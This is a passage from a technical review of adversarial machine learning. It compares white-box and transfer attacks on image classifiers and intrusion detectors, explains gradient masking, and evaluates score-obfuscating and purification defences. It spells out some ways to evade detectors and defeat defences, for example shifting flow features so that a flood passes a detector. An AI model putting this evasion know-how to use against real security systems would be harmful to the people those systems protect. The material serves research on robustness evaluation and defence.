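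A larger perturbation limit weakens the protection but doesn't remove it. At 16/255, LGV succeeded on 99.66% of images on the ordinary network and 15.16% on the adversarially trained one. TREMBA's rates were 99.84% and 32.67%, and doubling its queries raised its rate on the adversarially trained network to 37.79%. This gain of five points suggests that an attacker who makes more queries could do noticeably better, although Djilani and colleagues call the effect negligible.

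### How one network can give both results

Maho and colleagues' formula makes it possible to compare the two measures on the same models. A change of size $D$ leaves a fraction $2^{-D/D_{1/2}}$ of the originally correct labels intact, so the ASR is one minus that fraction. Putting in the half-distortions of the torchvision ResNet-50 and the adversarially trained one gives these estimates:

| Size of change allowed | White-box ASR: ordinary → adversarially trained | Black-box ASR: ordinary → adversarially trained |
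|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% → 3% | 2.5% → 0.7% |
| 1 | 99.9% → 24% | 22% → 7% |
| 4 | 100% → 66% | 63% → 24% |

When the permitted change has a size of 1, adversarial training prevents about 76 successful white-box attacks per hundred correctly classified images and only 15 successful black-box attacks. At a size of 4, it prevents 34 white-box successes and 39 black-box ones. Only the permitted change differs between rows. The half-distortions stay the same, so the white-box gain in half-distortion is always seven times the black-box gain.

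This happens because a success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. At the smallest limit, black-box attacks almost never succeed on the ordinary network, so adversarial training has few successes to prevent. At the largest limit, the white-box attack always succeeds on the ordinary network. Adversarial training makes the smallest change the attack needs much larger, but the attack still succeeds on two-thirds of the images because that change is within the limit.

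Djilani and colleagues' limit of 4/255 is close in scale to the last row. An attack that changes every pixel value by the full amount has a root mean square change of 4. The match is loose, because Djilani and colleagues capped the change to each pixel value, while Maho and colleagues looked for the smallest average change. The calculation also relies on a fitted curve rather than success rates measured at each limit.

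The two groups also tested different attacks. Rahmati and colleagues studied attacks that estimate the boundary's direction from labels, which a flatter boundary should make more effective. Djilani and colleagues ran only one label-only attack, SignFlip, which randomly reverses parts of the change to the image and keeps the reversals that work. It succeeded on 4.29% of images on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. They did not try GeoDA or HopSkipJump, so their low success rates don't show how far an attacker could exploit flatness within a limit of 4/255.

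Their query attacks also had limited budgets. Square made at most 1,000 queries per image, a tenth of its designers' limit. Quadrupling TREMBA's search at 4/255 raised its success rate on the adversarially trained network only from 3.56% to 5.24%. Its rate on the ordinary network was 89.56% with the standard budget, so a shortage of queries can't explain most of TREMBA's difference between the networks. It may explain more of the difference for Square, which relies entirely on queries and already did best against the adversarially trained network.

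### What newer defences add

In a second experiment, Djilani and colleagues attacked adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. The abstract mentions eight defences, but the paper tests nine models, built with four methods. Three use plain adversarial training. Four combine it with extensive pretraining, heavy data augmentation and other refinements. One changes the network's first layers, and one blends an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one.

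The refinements improved robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks. The success rate of AutoAttack, the white-box attack, fell from 42.87% on the largest plain model to 25.98% on Swin-L, the top-ranked refined model. Among the black-box attacks, Square's rate fell from 15.09% to 8.65% and LGV's from 2.58% to 1.03%. The white-box drop is by far the largest in percentage points but the smallest in proportion, at 39% compared with 43% for Square and 60% for LGV. The black-box drops are small in percentage points mainly because few of those attacks still succeeded after plain adversarial training.

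Djilani and colleagues see diminishing returns, and the comparison among the refined models supports this view. The large version of each network has roughly twice as many parameters as the base version, and it lowered the success rate of the white-box attack, AutoAttack, by one or two points. There was no clear gain against the black-box attacks. Square's success rate fell only from 8.90% to 8.56% on one type of network and from 8.71% to 8.65% on the other, and the transfer attacks' success rates stayed at around 1% or less.

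The blended model has better white-box robustness but worse black-box robustness. AutoAttack succeeded on 25.48% of its images, the lowest rate of the nine models. But BASES succeeded on 4.77%, compared with 1.26% for Swin-L and 2.83% for the plain adversarially trained ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model inside the blend causes this weakness, because the attacker's surrogates are also ordinary models and tend to make the same mistakes. The absolute rates are low, so the weakness would matter mainly to a defender facing very many attempts.

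### When the surrogate is adversarially trained too

Nearly all the transfer results so far come from ordinary surrogates. An attacker who suspects that the target has had adversarial training can use a surrogate with the same kind of training. When Djilani and colleagues tried this against Swin-L, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, and that of MI-FGSM rose from 0.51% to 8.94%. The average increase across all the attacks and the four defended targets in this experiment was about 6.5 percentage points.

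The same surrogates did badly against the ordinary ResNet-50, where BASES fell from 81.08% to 17.94% and MI-FGSM from 51.62% to 15.96%. The surrogate's resemblance to the target therefore mattered, rather than whether adversarial training makes a better surrogate in general.

Djilani and colleagues explain this by the weaknesses that models share. Ordinary models have many weaknesses in common, and adversarial training removes a large part of them. A change computed on an ordinary surrogate usually exploits one of the removed weaknesses, so it fails on a defended target. A change that fools a defended surrogate has to exploit a weakness that survives adversarial training, and the target may share it. To check this, they compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. The gradients of defended targets were closer in direction to those of defended surrogates than to those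 of ordinary ones, even when the networks differed in type and size.

One attack, LGV, provided an accidental test of this explanation. It trains its surrogate further at a high learning rate to collect variants of it, and none of the variants that Djilani and colleagues tested resisted AutoAttack on any image. GHOST started from the same surrogate but varied it without further training, and its variants kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54%. Against Swin-L, replacing an ordinary surrogate with the defended one raised GHOST's success rate from 0.53% to 8.16% but LGV's only from 1.10% to 1.57%, so most of the advantage disappeared when the surrogate lost its robustness.

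The choice of surrogate can determine whether adversarial training appears to help. Wang and Yu used PGD and surrogate models to attack an ordinary and an adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10. The surrogates differed from the targets only in their random starting weights and, where stated, their training.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, adversarially trained model | Change in points |
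|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.59% | 75.30% | −16.29 |
| Transfer, ordinary surrogate | 22.88% | 74.23% | +51.35 |
| Transfer, adversarially trained surrogate | 75.06% | 55.72% | −19.34 |
| White-box | 1.32% | 41.16% | +39.84 |

Adversarial training helps more against the black-box attack than against the white-box one when the surrogate is an ordinary model, but it seems to make the classifier do worse under attack when the surrogate is adversarially trained. Lower clean accuracy explains much of that loss but not all, since the attack reduces the number of correct predictions by about 18% for the ordinary model and 26% for the defended one.

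An attacker who adapts to the target, which neither comparison describes, would use the ordinary surrogate against the ordinary model and the adversarially trained surrogate against the defended one. Against this attacker, adversarial training raises accuracy from 22.88% to 55.72%. That gain of about 33 points is substantial, but smaller than the white-box gain of 40 points.

Other experiments on CIFAR-10 differ on how much a defended surrogate helps the attacker. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the model when its output changes under attack. Their model's accuracy was 88.64% on clean images, 87.60% against transfer from an ordinary surrogate, 70.14% against transfer from an adversarially trained one, and 49.14% under white-box PGD. A standard adversarially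 trained model showed a similar drop, from 84.39% with an ordinary surrogate to 66.00% with a TRADES surrogate. Testing with ordinary surrogates alone would have missed almost all of the accuracy loss that transfer attacks could cause.

In Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, by contrast, transfer attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate, a ResNet-50, barely lowered the target's accuracy. The target, a small eight-layer network that was also adversarially trained, scored 66.31% on clean images, 65.60% under transfer and 40.02% under white-box PGD. The difference in architecture may explain this, since the surrogates in Wang and Yu and in Zhang and colleagues had the same architecture as their targets. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the architecture while holding everything else fixed.

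Transfer attacks also did so little damage that a better defence had little left to prevent. Wang and colleagues tested a version of adversarial training that starts with weak attacks and strengthens them as training proceeds. It raised accuracy from 65.60% to 72.02% under transfer attacks and from 40.02% to 42.40% under white-box PGD. Clean accuracy also rose by almost six points, so less than one point of the 6.4-point gain under transfer came from the attack doing less damage. The larger gain under transfer therefore does not show that the method helps mainly against black-box attacks.

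Wang and Yu suggest that keeping the training method secret could be an important part of defending against black-box attacks. In their results, the defended model kept 74% accuracy when the attacker used an ordinary surrogate and 56% when the attacker used a matching one, so secrecy might preserve some accuracy. But an attacker who can submit two versions of each input doesn't need to know how the target was trained, because they can compute one version on each kind of surrogate and send both.

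## When is a white-box gain false?

A white-box gain is false when the defence makes the attack used in the test fail without making the model harder to fool. The usual cause is gradient masking, which defeats attacks that follow the model's own gradient but may not stop attacks computed on a surrogate model. The measured white-box gain is then large and the black-box gain small.

### How a gradient can mislead

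Suppose a detector uses one rescaled feature, the packet rate $x$, and flags a flow when $z > 0$. The attacker has a flood with $x = 0.8$ and may move $x$ by up to 0.4. Here are three invented detectors:

$$\text{smooth:}\quad z = 4(x-0.5)$$

$$\text{flat:}\quad z = 4\big(r(x)-0.5\big), \quad r(x) = 1 \text{ if } x > 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{jagged:}\quad z = 4(x-0.5) - 0.1\sin\big(100(x-0.8)\big)$$

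They give the same verdict on every flow except some with a packet rate within 0.025 of 0.5. All three flag the flood at 0.8 and would pass it at 0.4, so an adversarial input exists within the attacker's limit each time. The gradient attacks do very differently, though:

- On the smooth detector, $z$ rises with $x$, so FGSM lowers the packet rate to 0.4 and the flood passes.
- On the flat detector, $z$ equals 2 everywhere above 0.5. The gradient at 0.8 is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves from there.
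- On the jagged detector, the ripple changes $z$ by at most 0.1, but it is so steep that the slope at 0.8 is $4 - 10 = -6$. FGSM therefore raises the packet rate to 1.2, which makes the flood look more malicious. PGD with very small steps gets stuck at about 0.81, in the first dip of the ripple.

An attacker who follows the gradient of a smooth surrogate, such as $z = 3(x - 0.45)$, lowers the packet rate to 0.4 and evades all three detectors. On this flow, the flat and jagged detectors would look perfectly robust to white-box attacks and not at all robust to transfer attacks. A white-box attacker could have built the same surrogate, so the white-box result shows only that the attack was weak.

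### Early signs in digit classifiers

Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained two digit classifiers with FGSM, one on perturbations of size 0.15 and the other on perturbations of size 0.3. They then compared direct and surrogate-based FGSM attacks on each classifier. The table gives the share of adversarial digits that each classifier got wrong.

| Size in training | Size in attack | Direct attack | Attack through a surrogate |
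|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Papernot and colleagues conclude that training on small perturbations only masks the gradient, while training on larger ones can also stop the surrogate attack. The comparison slightly disadvantages the classifier trained on small perturbations, because both attacks on it used perturbations at least twice as large as any in its training. But the direct attack had the same perturbation limit as the surrogate attack and was much less successful, which suggests masking. The direct attack took only one step, however, and they did not check whether more steps would have closed the gap.

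They found the same pattern with defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened class probabilities instead of plain labels. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to the distilled network, but succeeded when they crafted the examples on an undistilled surrogate, however much they had softened the probabilities. They suspect that distillation shrinks the gradients around the training examples, leaving them small as in the flat detector.

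### Training that spoils its own attack

Adversarial training can also produce the jagged kind of masking, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training with a single gradient step is much cheaper than training with PGD. It replaces the worst permitted change to each input with the change that FGSM finds:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \big[ L(\theta, x^{\text{FGSM}}_\theta, y) \big]$$

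The subscript on $x^{\text{FGSM}}_\theta$ means that the training examples are generated using the gradient of the network being trained. Training can therefore lower this loss either by making the network robust or by changing the shape of the loss around each input so that the FGSM step produces a harmless example. A flexible enough network can reach the minimum either way.

Tramèr and colleagues found this second outcome in Inception v3, an image classifier that an earlier project had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely. After this step, the loss on the ordinary network was 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17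 against 0.10), so it had not vanished, but it pointed in poor directions, as on the jagged detector.

They then added a random step before the gradient step. The attack spends half its perturbation limit on a random change to every pixel and the other half on a gradient step from the new position. The first move is meant to escape the ripples around the original image. These are the error rates on 10,000 images, with a limit of 16/256 of the pixel range:

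| White-box attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Against the adversarially trained network, a random step followed by a gradient step was a stronger attack than two gradient steps. The gradient at the original image was therefore a worse direction for the first step than a random one.

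The random step also removes much of the apparent gain. With one gradient step, adversarial training seems to cut white-box error by 43 points. When each network is tested against whichever of the three attacks raises its error most, error falls from 86.3% to 64.8%, a gain of 21.5 points. Longer attacks might shrink that gain further. Against the worst of the transfer attacks that Tramèr and colleagues tried, error fell from 51.2% to 40.8%, a gain of 10.4 points. The white-box gain is still larger than the transfer gain, but by much less than the single-step test suggested.

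### Training on other models' attacks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training to prevent this kind of masking. It also trains the network on adversarial examples computed on other, already trained networks. The network can't weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify them correctly. The table shows the error rates of four versions of Inception v3.

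| Training | Clean images | White-box, one gradient step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two other networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three other networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

With three other networks, white-box error rises from 26.6% to 43.3%, so the repair looks worse by that measure alone. The error rises partly because the network trained on fewer examples computed from its own gradient, and probably partly because attackers can use that gradient again. The single step now reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, almost as much as on the ordinary network, and two gradient steps again did better than a random step followed by one gradient step.

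The lower transfer error is a real gain, though the training reduced clean accuracy by about two points. A larger network with ensemble training came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition, averaging 95.3% accuracy under black-box attacks from other entrants. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without an attack. Neither result covers query attacks on the defended network, which Tramèr and colleagues left to later work.

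Ensemble training did not make the networks robust to stronger white-box attacks. Error under the iterative and random-step attacks stayed about as high as with single-step training. Wang and Yu found an even wider gap between transfer and white-box accuracy in their own version, which took all its adversarial examples from one ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 it kept between 67% and 85% accuracy under six transfer attacks, but only 11.35% under white-box PGD. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it kept at least 88% under transfer attacks and 0.00% under white-box PGD. Removing the false white-box gain can leave a defence that works almost only against black-box attackers.

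### Seven defences at one conference

By 2018, designers commonly tested their defences with iterative attacks such as PGD, but masking could defeat these attacks too. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that follows from a defence's design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits the designers had set.

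They sort the causes into three types. A *shattered* gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. A *stochastic* gradient changes from one try to the next because the defence is random. A *vanishing or exploding* gradient becomes too small or too large to use after a very long computation. The table gives an example or two of each.

| Type | Defence | Accuracy in the designers' attacks | Accuracy in the new attacks |
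|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Shattered and stochastic | Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |

The attack on shattered gradients runs the defence as usual to get the model's output, but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. In the flat detector, the rounding function $r(x)$ has a slope of zero but stays roughly equal to $x$, so the attacker treats the slope as 1. The gradient of $z$ is then 4. The attacker lowers the packet rate to 0.4, and the real detector passes the flood. The same method worked on PixelDefend because the attacker no longer had to differentiate through the long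 computation.

Athalye and colleagues attacked random defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One of these defences was random resizing and padding, whose designers had dismissed an attack over a large number of draws as computationally impossible. The averaged attack still made the model choose the attacker's target class every time, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model in ten out of ten tries.

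Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. It was the one defence that was only partly broken, as the attack succeeded on 45% of images.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but a transfer attack from an adversarially trained model reduced accuracy to 67%. The transfer attack's greater success should have aroused suspicion from the start. The encoding ultimately did not help, since adversarial training with PGD kept 47% accuracy without it, compared with 30% for the combined defence, which had trained against a weaker attack.

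Only PGD adversarial training and a related method survived. This suggests that the two defences are robust but doesn't prove it, since a stronger attack might still break them.

### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** This happened with thermometer encoding and with single-step adversarial training.
- **More steps do not help.** An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck, as PGD does on the jagged detector.
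- **An unlimited perturbation does not reach 100% success.** With no limit, an attacker could replace a malicious input with a benign one, so any failure is the attack's fault.
- **A larger limit does not raise the success rate.** On the jagged detector, PGD with small steps stops at about 0.81 whether the limit is 0.4 or 4.
- **Random sampling succeeds where the gradient fails.** On the flat detector, one random point in eight within the limit evades detection. Evasive points may be far rarer among 42 features, and Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more.

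A model can mask its gradients without showing all five signs. Tramèr and colleagues' network passed the second check because two gradient steps raised its error from 26.6% to 58.3%, but it was still masking its gradients. A model may also pass the first check only because the surrogate was poor.

The unlimited-perturbation check can mislead in intrusion detection. If an experimenter holds some features fixed so that the traffic keeps working, there may be no way to make a malicious flow look benign, and a success rate below 100% could be correct. The check is safer in feature space with every feature free to move. Many of the resulting rows would be impossible as traffic, but that is acceptable because the check tests the attack rather than the network's security.

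White-box attacks do succeed more often than black-box attacks against some recent image defences, as expected. On the adversarially trained ResNets that Djilani and colleagues tested, the white-box AutoAttack succeeded far more often than Square, the best black-box attack. Square uses no gradients, so it would probably have come much closer to AutoAttack's success rate if gradient masking had caused most of AutoAttack's failures. However, Square's small query budget weakens this evidence.

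Gradient masking still affects results in intrusion detection. elShehaby and Matrawy noticed it in their own 2026 defence, but their gradient-based tests can't measure how robust the defence would be against an attacker who bypassed the masking.

### Detectors built from decision trees

Many intrusion detectors use decision trees, or forests that combine the votes of many trees, instead of neural networks. A tree classifies a flow by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. The flat detector is a tree with a single threshold. Between thresholds the output is constant, so the gradient is zero, and at a threshold the output jumps, so no gradient exists. Adding trees makes the jumps smaller and more numerous, but the output stays flat between them.

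FGSM and PGD can't work directly on a standard tree or forest, because it has no useful gradient. When researchers report either one as a "white-box" attack on a forest, the gradient must have come from another model, such as a neural network trained on the same flows. The attack is then a transfer attack, even if the researchers had full access to the forest.

An attacker who can read a decision tree may evade it where one using a linear surrogate fails. In an invented example, a tree flags a flow when the packet rate is above 0.5 and the mean packet size is below 0.4. The attacker has a flood with values $(0.8,\ 0.2)$ and may move each feature by up to 0.2. An attacker who can read the tree evades it by raising the packet size to 0.4. One who relies on a linear surrogate with weights $(1.2,\ 0.3)$ lowers both features, to $(0.6,\ 0.0)$, and the tree still flags the flood. Calling the second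 attack white-box would make the tree look robust when it isn't.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) introduced a method for crafting adversarial inputs against decision trees, so an experimenter with access to the model doesn't have to rely on a surrogate.

Surrogates may also copy trees badly. When Papernot and colleagues trained neural-network surrogates on labels from various digit classifiers, the surrogates agreed with a decision tree on only 49% to 63% of test digits, compared with 77% to 89% for the other kinds of model. The researchers suggest that the tree's abrupt jumps may be the reason. A transfer attack can still succeed when agreement is low, as their attack on MetaMind did with an inaccurate surrogate. But low agreement is another reason to doubt a forest's apparent robustness when the only attack tried on it was transferred from a neural network.

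## What do defences built against black-box attackers gain and lose?

Some defences protect a classifier well against black-box attackers but hardly at all against attackers who know the model. They usually keep nearly all of its clean accuracy, which adversarial training often does not. They interfere with something a black-box attacker relies on, such as the scores the model returns, but leave many adversarial inputs within the permitted set, so an attacker who finds those inputs another way still succeeds. The experiments below all use image classifiers.

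### Returning misleading scores

Score-based attacks such as Square track the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The attacker keeps each change that lowers the margin, and the model makes an error once the margin drops below zero. A defender can classify the input as usual and then alter the scores before returning them, without changing which label scores highest.

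Because the defence alters the model's scores but keeps every input's label, clean accuracy can't change and every adversarial input still works. A white-box attacker who ignores the altered scores and attacks the underlying model will succeed exactly as often as without the defence, as will a transfer attacker or a query attacker who uses only labels.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA, 2022) divides the range of margins into equal intervals, and its linear version reverses the order within each interval. With intervals of length 6, it returns 1 for a true margin of 5 and 2 for a true margin of 4, so the attacker's progress looks like a setback. But an attacker who suspects this can keep the changes that raise the returned margin. A later version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches to mislead attackers in both directions. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, beat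 AAA-sine by switching direction whenever the attack stalled.

Their own defence, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), also works in intervals of length $\tau$. For a true margin $b + r$, where $b$ is the start of the interval, it returns one of two readings:

$$\text{high:}\quad b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r \qquad\qquad \text{low:}\quad b + h\tau - h\,r$$

With their settings of $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, the readings in the interval just above zero are:

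| True margin | High reading | Low reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Narrow bands of the true margin, each 0.12 wide, alternate between high and low readings, and the attacker can't tell which kind of band a reading comes from. Suppose the attacker starts at a margin of 5, which reads 5.3, and keeps a change that lowers it to 4, which reads 0.6. A further change to 3 would read 0.9 or 3.9. Both are higher than 0.6, so the attacker rejects the change, and the search is stuck unless a single change takes the margin below zero. Looking for higher readings instead doesn't help for long. The attacker would accept a margin of 3 that reads 3.9, but would then reject a margin of 2, which reads 3.2 or 1.2, because both are lower than 3.9.

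Fu and colleagues ran Square with 2,500 queries per image on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended model classified correctly. They tried four rules for deciding which changes to keep. The table gives the accuracy of one network, WideResNet-50, under each rule. The "input noise" defence adds random noise to every input.

| Attacker's rule | Undefended | Input noise | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
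|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Keep half of the changes that look worse | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD has the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9%, which was measured under simulated annealing. This attack accepts changes that look worse, often at first and less often later. But it is a weak attack, since it leaves even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy. At its starting temperature, it accepts about 79% of changes that worsen the margin by 6, so it begins close to a random walk. A better attack might reduce DLD's accuracy further.

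Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the ordinary attack, for a version of DLD that picks the high reading at random with probability $p$. If the original margin is at least $\tau$ and no single step changes it by as much as $\epsilon$, the attack succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$$

however many queries the attacker makes. With $\tau = 6$, $p = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 1$, that is 3%. In the experiment, however, the attack succeeded on about 30% of images against this version. Either Square's steps were too large or many images started with too small a margin for the guarantee to mean much.

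### Why repeating a query defeats noise but not a fixed bias

A defender can distort scores by adding random noise or by adding a bias $b(x)$ that is always the same for the same input. If the true score is $s(x)$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $N$ answers to the same query is

$$\bar{s}_N(x) = s(x) + b(x) + \text{an error of typical size } \sigma/\sqrt{N}$$

The error shrinks as the attacker repeats the query, while the bias stays the same.

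Suppose a detector's true scores are 0.60 for a malicious flow and 0.58 for an altered copy, and an attacker wants to find which scores lower. If the defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each answer, an attacker who queries each flow once will pick the wrong one 44% of the time. Averaging 400 answers for each flow reduces that to about 0.2%. If the defence instead always adds 0.05 to the altered copy's score, the attacker sees 0.63 for the copy and 0.60 for the original, and picks the wrong one however many queries they make.

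Like added noise, the random version of DLD is vulnerable to repeated queries. An attacker can repeat a query until two different readings appear, take the larger as the high reading, and then search for changes that lower the high reading. Fu and colleagues calculate that seeing both readings takes five queries on average when $p = 0.5$. The correct figure is three, because the attacker needs one query to see the first reading and an average of two more to see the other. Because of this weakness, Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed version, which gives the same reading each time a query is repeated.

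A fixed bias can fail if the attacker works out its pattern. AAA-linear always gives the same answer to the same input, yet one change to the attacker's rule cut its accuracy from 73.4% to 22.2%.

### A bias aimed at the gradient

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, calculate a fixed bias separately for each input. Let $f$ be the true margin and $\tilde f$ the margin computed from the returned scores. Their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) looks for scores that solve

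$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi$$

where $\hat y$ and $\tilde y$ are the true and returned lists of class probabilities. The inner product is small or negative when the direction the attacker infers from the scores differs from the one that really lowers the margin. The constraint limits the total change to the probabilities, and a final step restores the original top label if it has changed. GCD solves the problem only approximately, because the best scores depend on gradients that themselves depend on the scores.

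On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, GCD cut Square's success rate from 87.76% to 4.15% under a limit on the overall size of the change, and from 99.38% to 30.71% under a limit on the change to each pixel value. The attacks that still succeeded were short, averaging 21 and 11 queries respectively, compared with 466 and 112 on the undefended model. Most of them must have succeeded through lucky guesses before the attacker had followed the scores for long, and misleading scores can't prevent such guesses.

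Javeri and colleagues attribute the gain to the angle between the true direction and the one the attacker infers. Over 100 steps of the Square attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, that angle averaged about 25 to 28 degrees. This seems too small to explain the whole effect. A small step 28 degrees off course still makes 88% as much progress as a perfectly aimed one, and by their theory a random search would misjudge only about 16% of very small steps. Square takes large steps, so the altered scores may mislead it more than the angle suggests. Javeri and colleagues accept that the angles alone don't establish the cause.

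They also tested two adaptive versions of Square on ImageNet, using a vision transformer. One averages ten answers to each query, and the other, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls. The table gives the success rates against GCD, AAA-sine and random logit scaling, which multiplies the model's raw scores by a random factor.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Random logit scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% |
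| AAA-sine | 21.94% | 40.53% |
| GCD | 24.04% | 30.12% |

As expected, averaging did better against the random defence and reversing did better against the regular pattern. GCD has the lowest worst-case attack success rate, but averaging hardly tests it, because averaging ten identical answers changes nothing. Neither attack used knowledge of how GCD chooses its bias. The ordinary Square attack succeeded on 12.38% of images on this network under the limit on the overall size of the change, and on 33.83% under the limit on the change to each pixel value. The adaptive attacks more than doubled the ordinary success rate if they were tested under the first limit, but fell short of it if they were tested under the second.

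GCD adds about 15% to the time per query and distorts the scores considerably. On ImageNet, the total change in the probabilities averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25, although $\xi$ was 0.5. Rescaling the scores after the optimisation may explain the excess. In a two-class detector, a total change of 0.58 could turn a score of 0.95 into 0.66. Analysts who rank alerts by score would need the true values, so the operator would have to alter only the scores that outsiders see. Altering scores has no benefit if the NIDS doesn't return them to outsiders.

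### Moving the input away from the boundary

Alfarra and colleagues alter the input instead of the scores. Their anti-adversary layer changes the input, usually in two gradient steps, to make the model more confident in the label it first predicted. The layer then returns the model's output for the changed input. The method needs no retraining.

The two-feature detector from the first section shows the limits of this idea. It computes $z = 1.5x_1 - 1.0x_2 - 0.2$ and gives the flood at $(0.8,\ 0.2)$ a $z$ of 0.8. A layer that moves each feature by 0.3 changes the flood to $(1.1,\ -0.1)$ and raises $z$ to 1.55. But the adversarial flood at $(0.4,\ 0.6)$ has a $z$ of $-0.2$, which classifies it as benign, so the layer moves it the other way, to $(0.1,\ 0.9)$. This lowers $z$ to $-0.95$, and the detector misclassifies the flood with more confidence than before. On a linear detector, this layer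 changes every score but leaves the labels the same, so it protects only against attackers who follow scores or gradients.

The layer worked very well against such attackers. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model was only 4.8% accurate under NES, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient, with 10,000 queries. Adding the layer raised this to 72.7%, while clean accuracy stayed at 93.7%. Alfarra and colleagues also added the layer to AWP, an adversarially trained model, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%.

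They concede that any change that fools the bare model also fools the defended one. They conclude that the bare model's robustness is a lower bound on the defended model's, but it is actually an upper bound, because the defended model has at least as many adversarial inputs. An attacker could run AutoAttack on the bare AWP model and submit the resulting inputs to the defended model, which would reduce its accuracy to 60.53% or less. The reported 79.21% is therefore not a real gain in white-box robustness.

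Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, confirmed this with RayS, a black-box attack that uses only labels. Under RayS, the defended model had 66.6% accuracy, the same as the model without the layer, so even the layer's black-box gain disappears when the attacker ignores the scores. The layer also made each classification take eight times as long.

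The layer was one of nine defences Croce and colleagues studied that optimise the input or the model at run time. They measured lower accuracy than had been reported for all nine, and four made an already robust model less robust. The largest improvement they measured came from a defence that purifies images with a generative model. It raised an ordinary model's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, well below the 69.71% its designers had reported and below the better adversarially trained models. It also took 176 times as long to run.

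### Removing the perturbation

*MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) puts a second neural network in front of the classifier to estimate the attacker's perturbation of an image and subtract it. Unlike the score-altering defences, it can turn an adversarial input back into one that the classifier labels correctly.

This network trains on clean images and on transfer attacks from many pretrained classifiers. After each batch, the method chooses the next classifier at random, favouring those whose outputs differ most from the current one's and those it has used least. This is meant to keep the network from learning to remove only one classifier's kind of perturbation.

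The table gives the lowest accuracy across the attacks in each test. The tests use Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the target is ResNet-34. In the fourth row, the attacker knows the designs of the target and the defence and has their training data, but must train a copy from different starting weights.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
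| None | 76.37% | 58.39% | 74.86% |
| Transfer from ShuffleNet, another image network | 0.44% | 55.59% | 68.80% |
| Transfer from a vision transformer | 26.77% | 56.15% | 64.26% |
| Transfer from a copy of the defended system | 1.07% | 29.04% | 51.29% |
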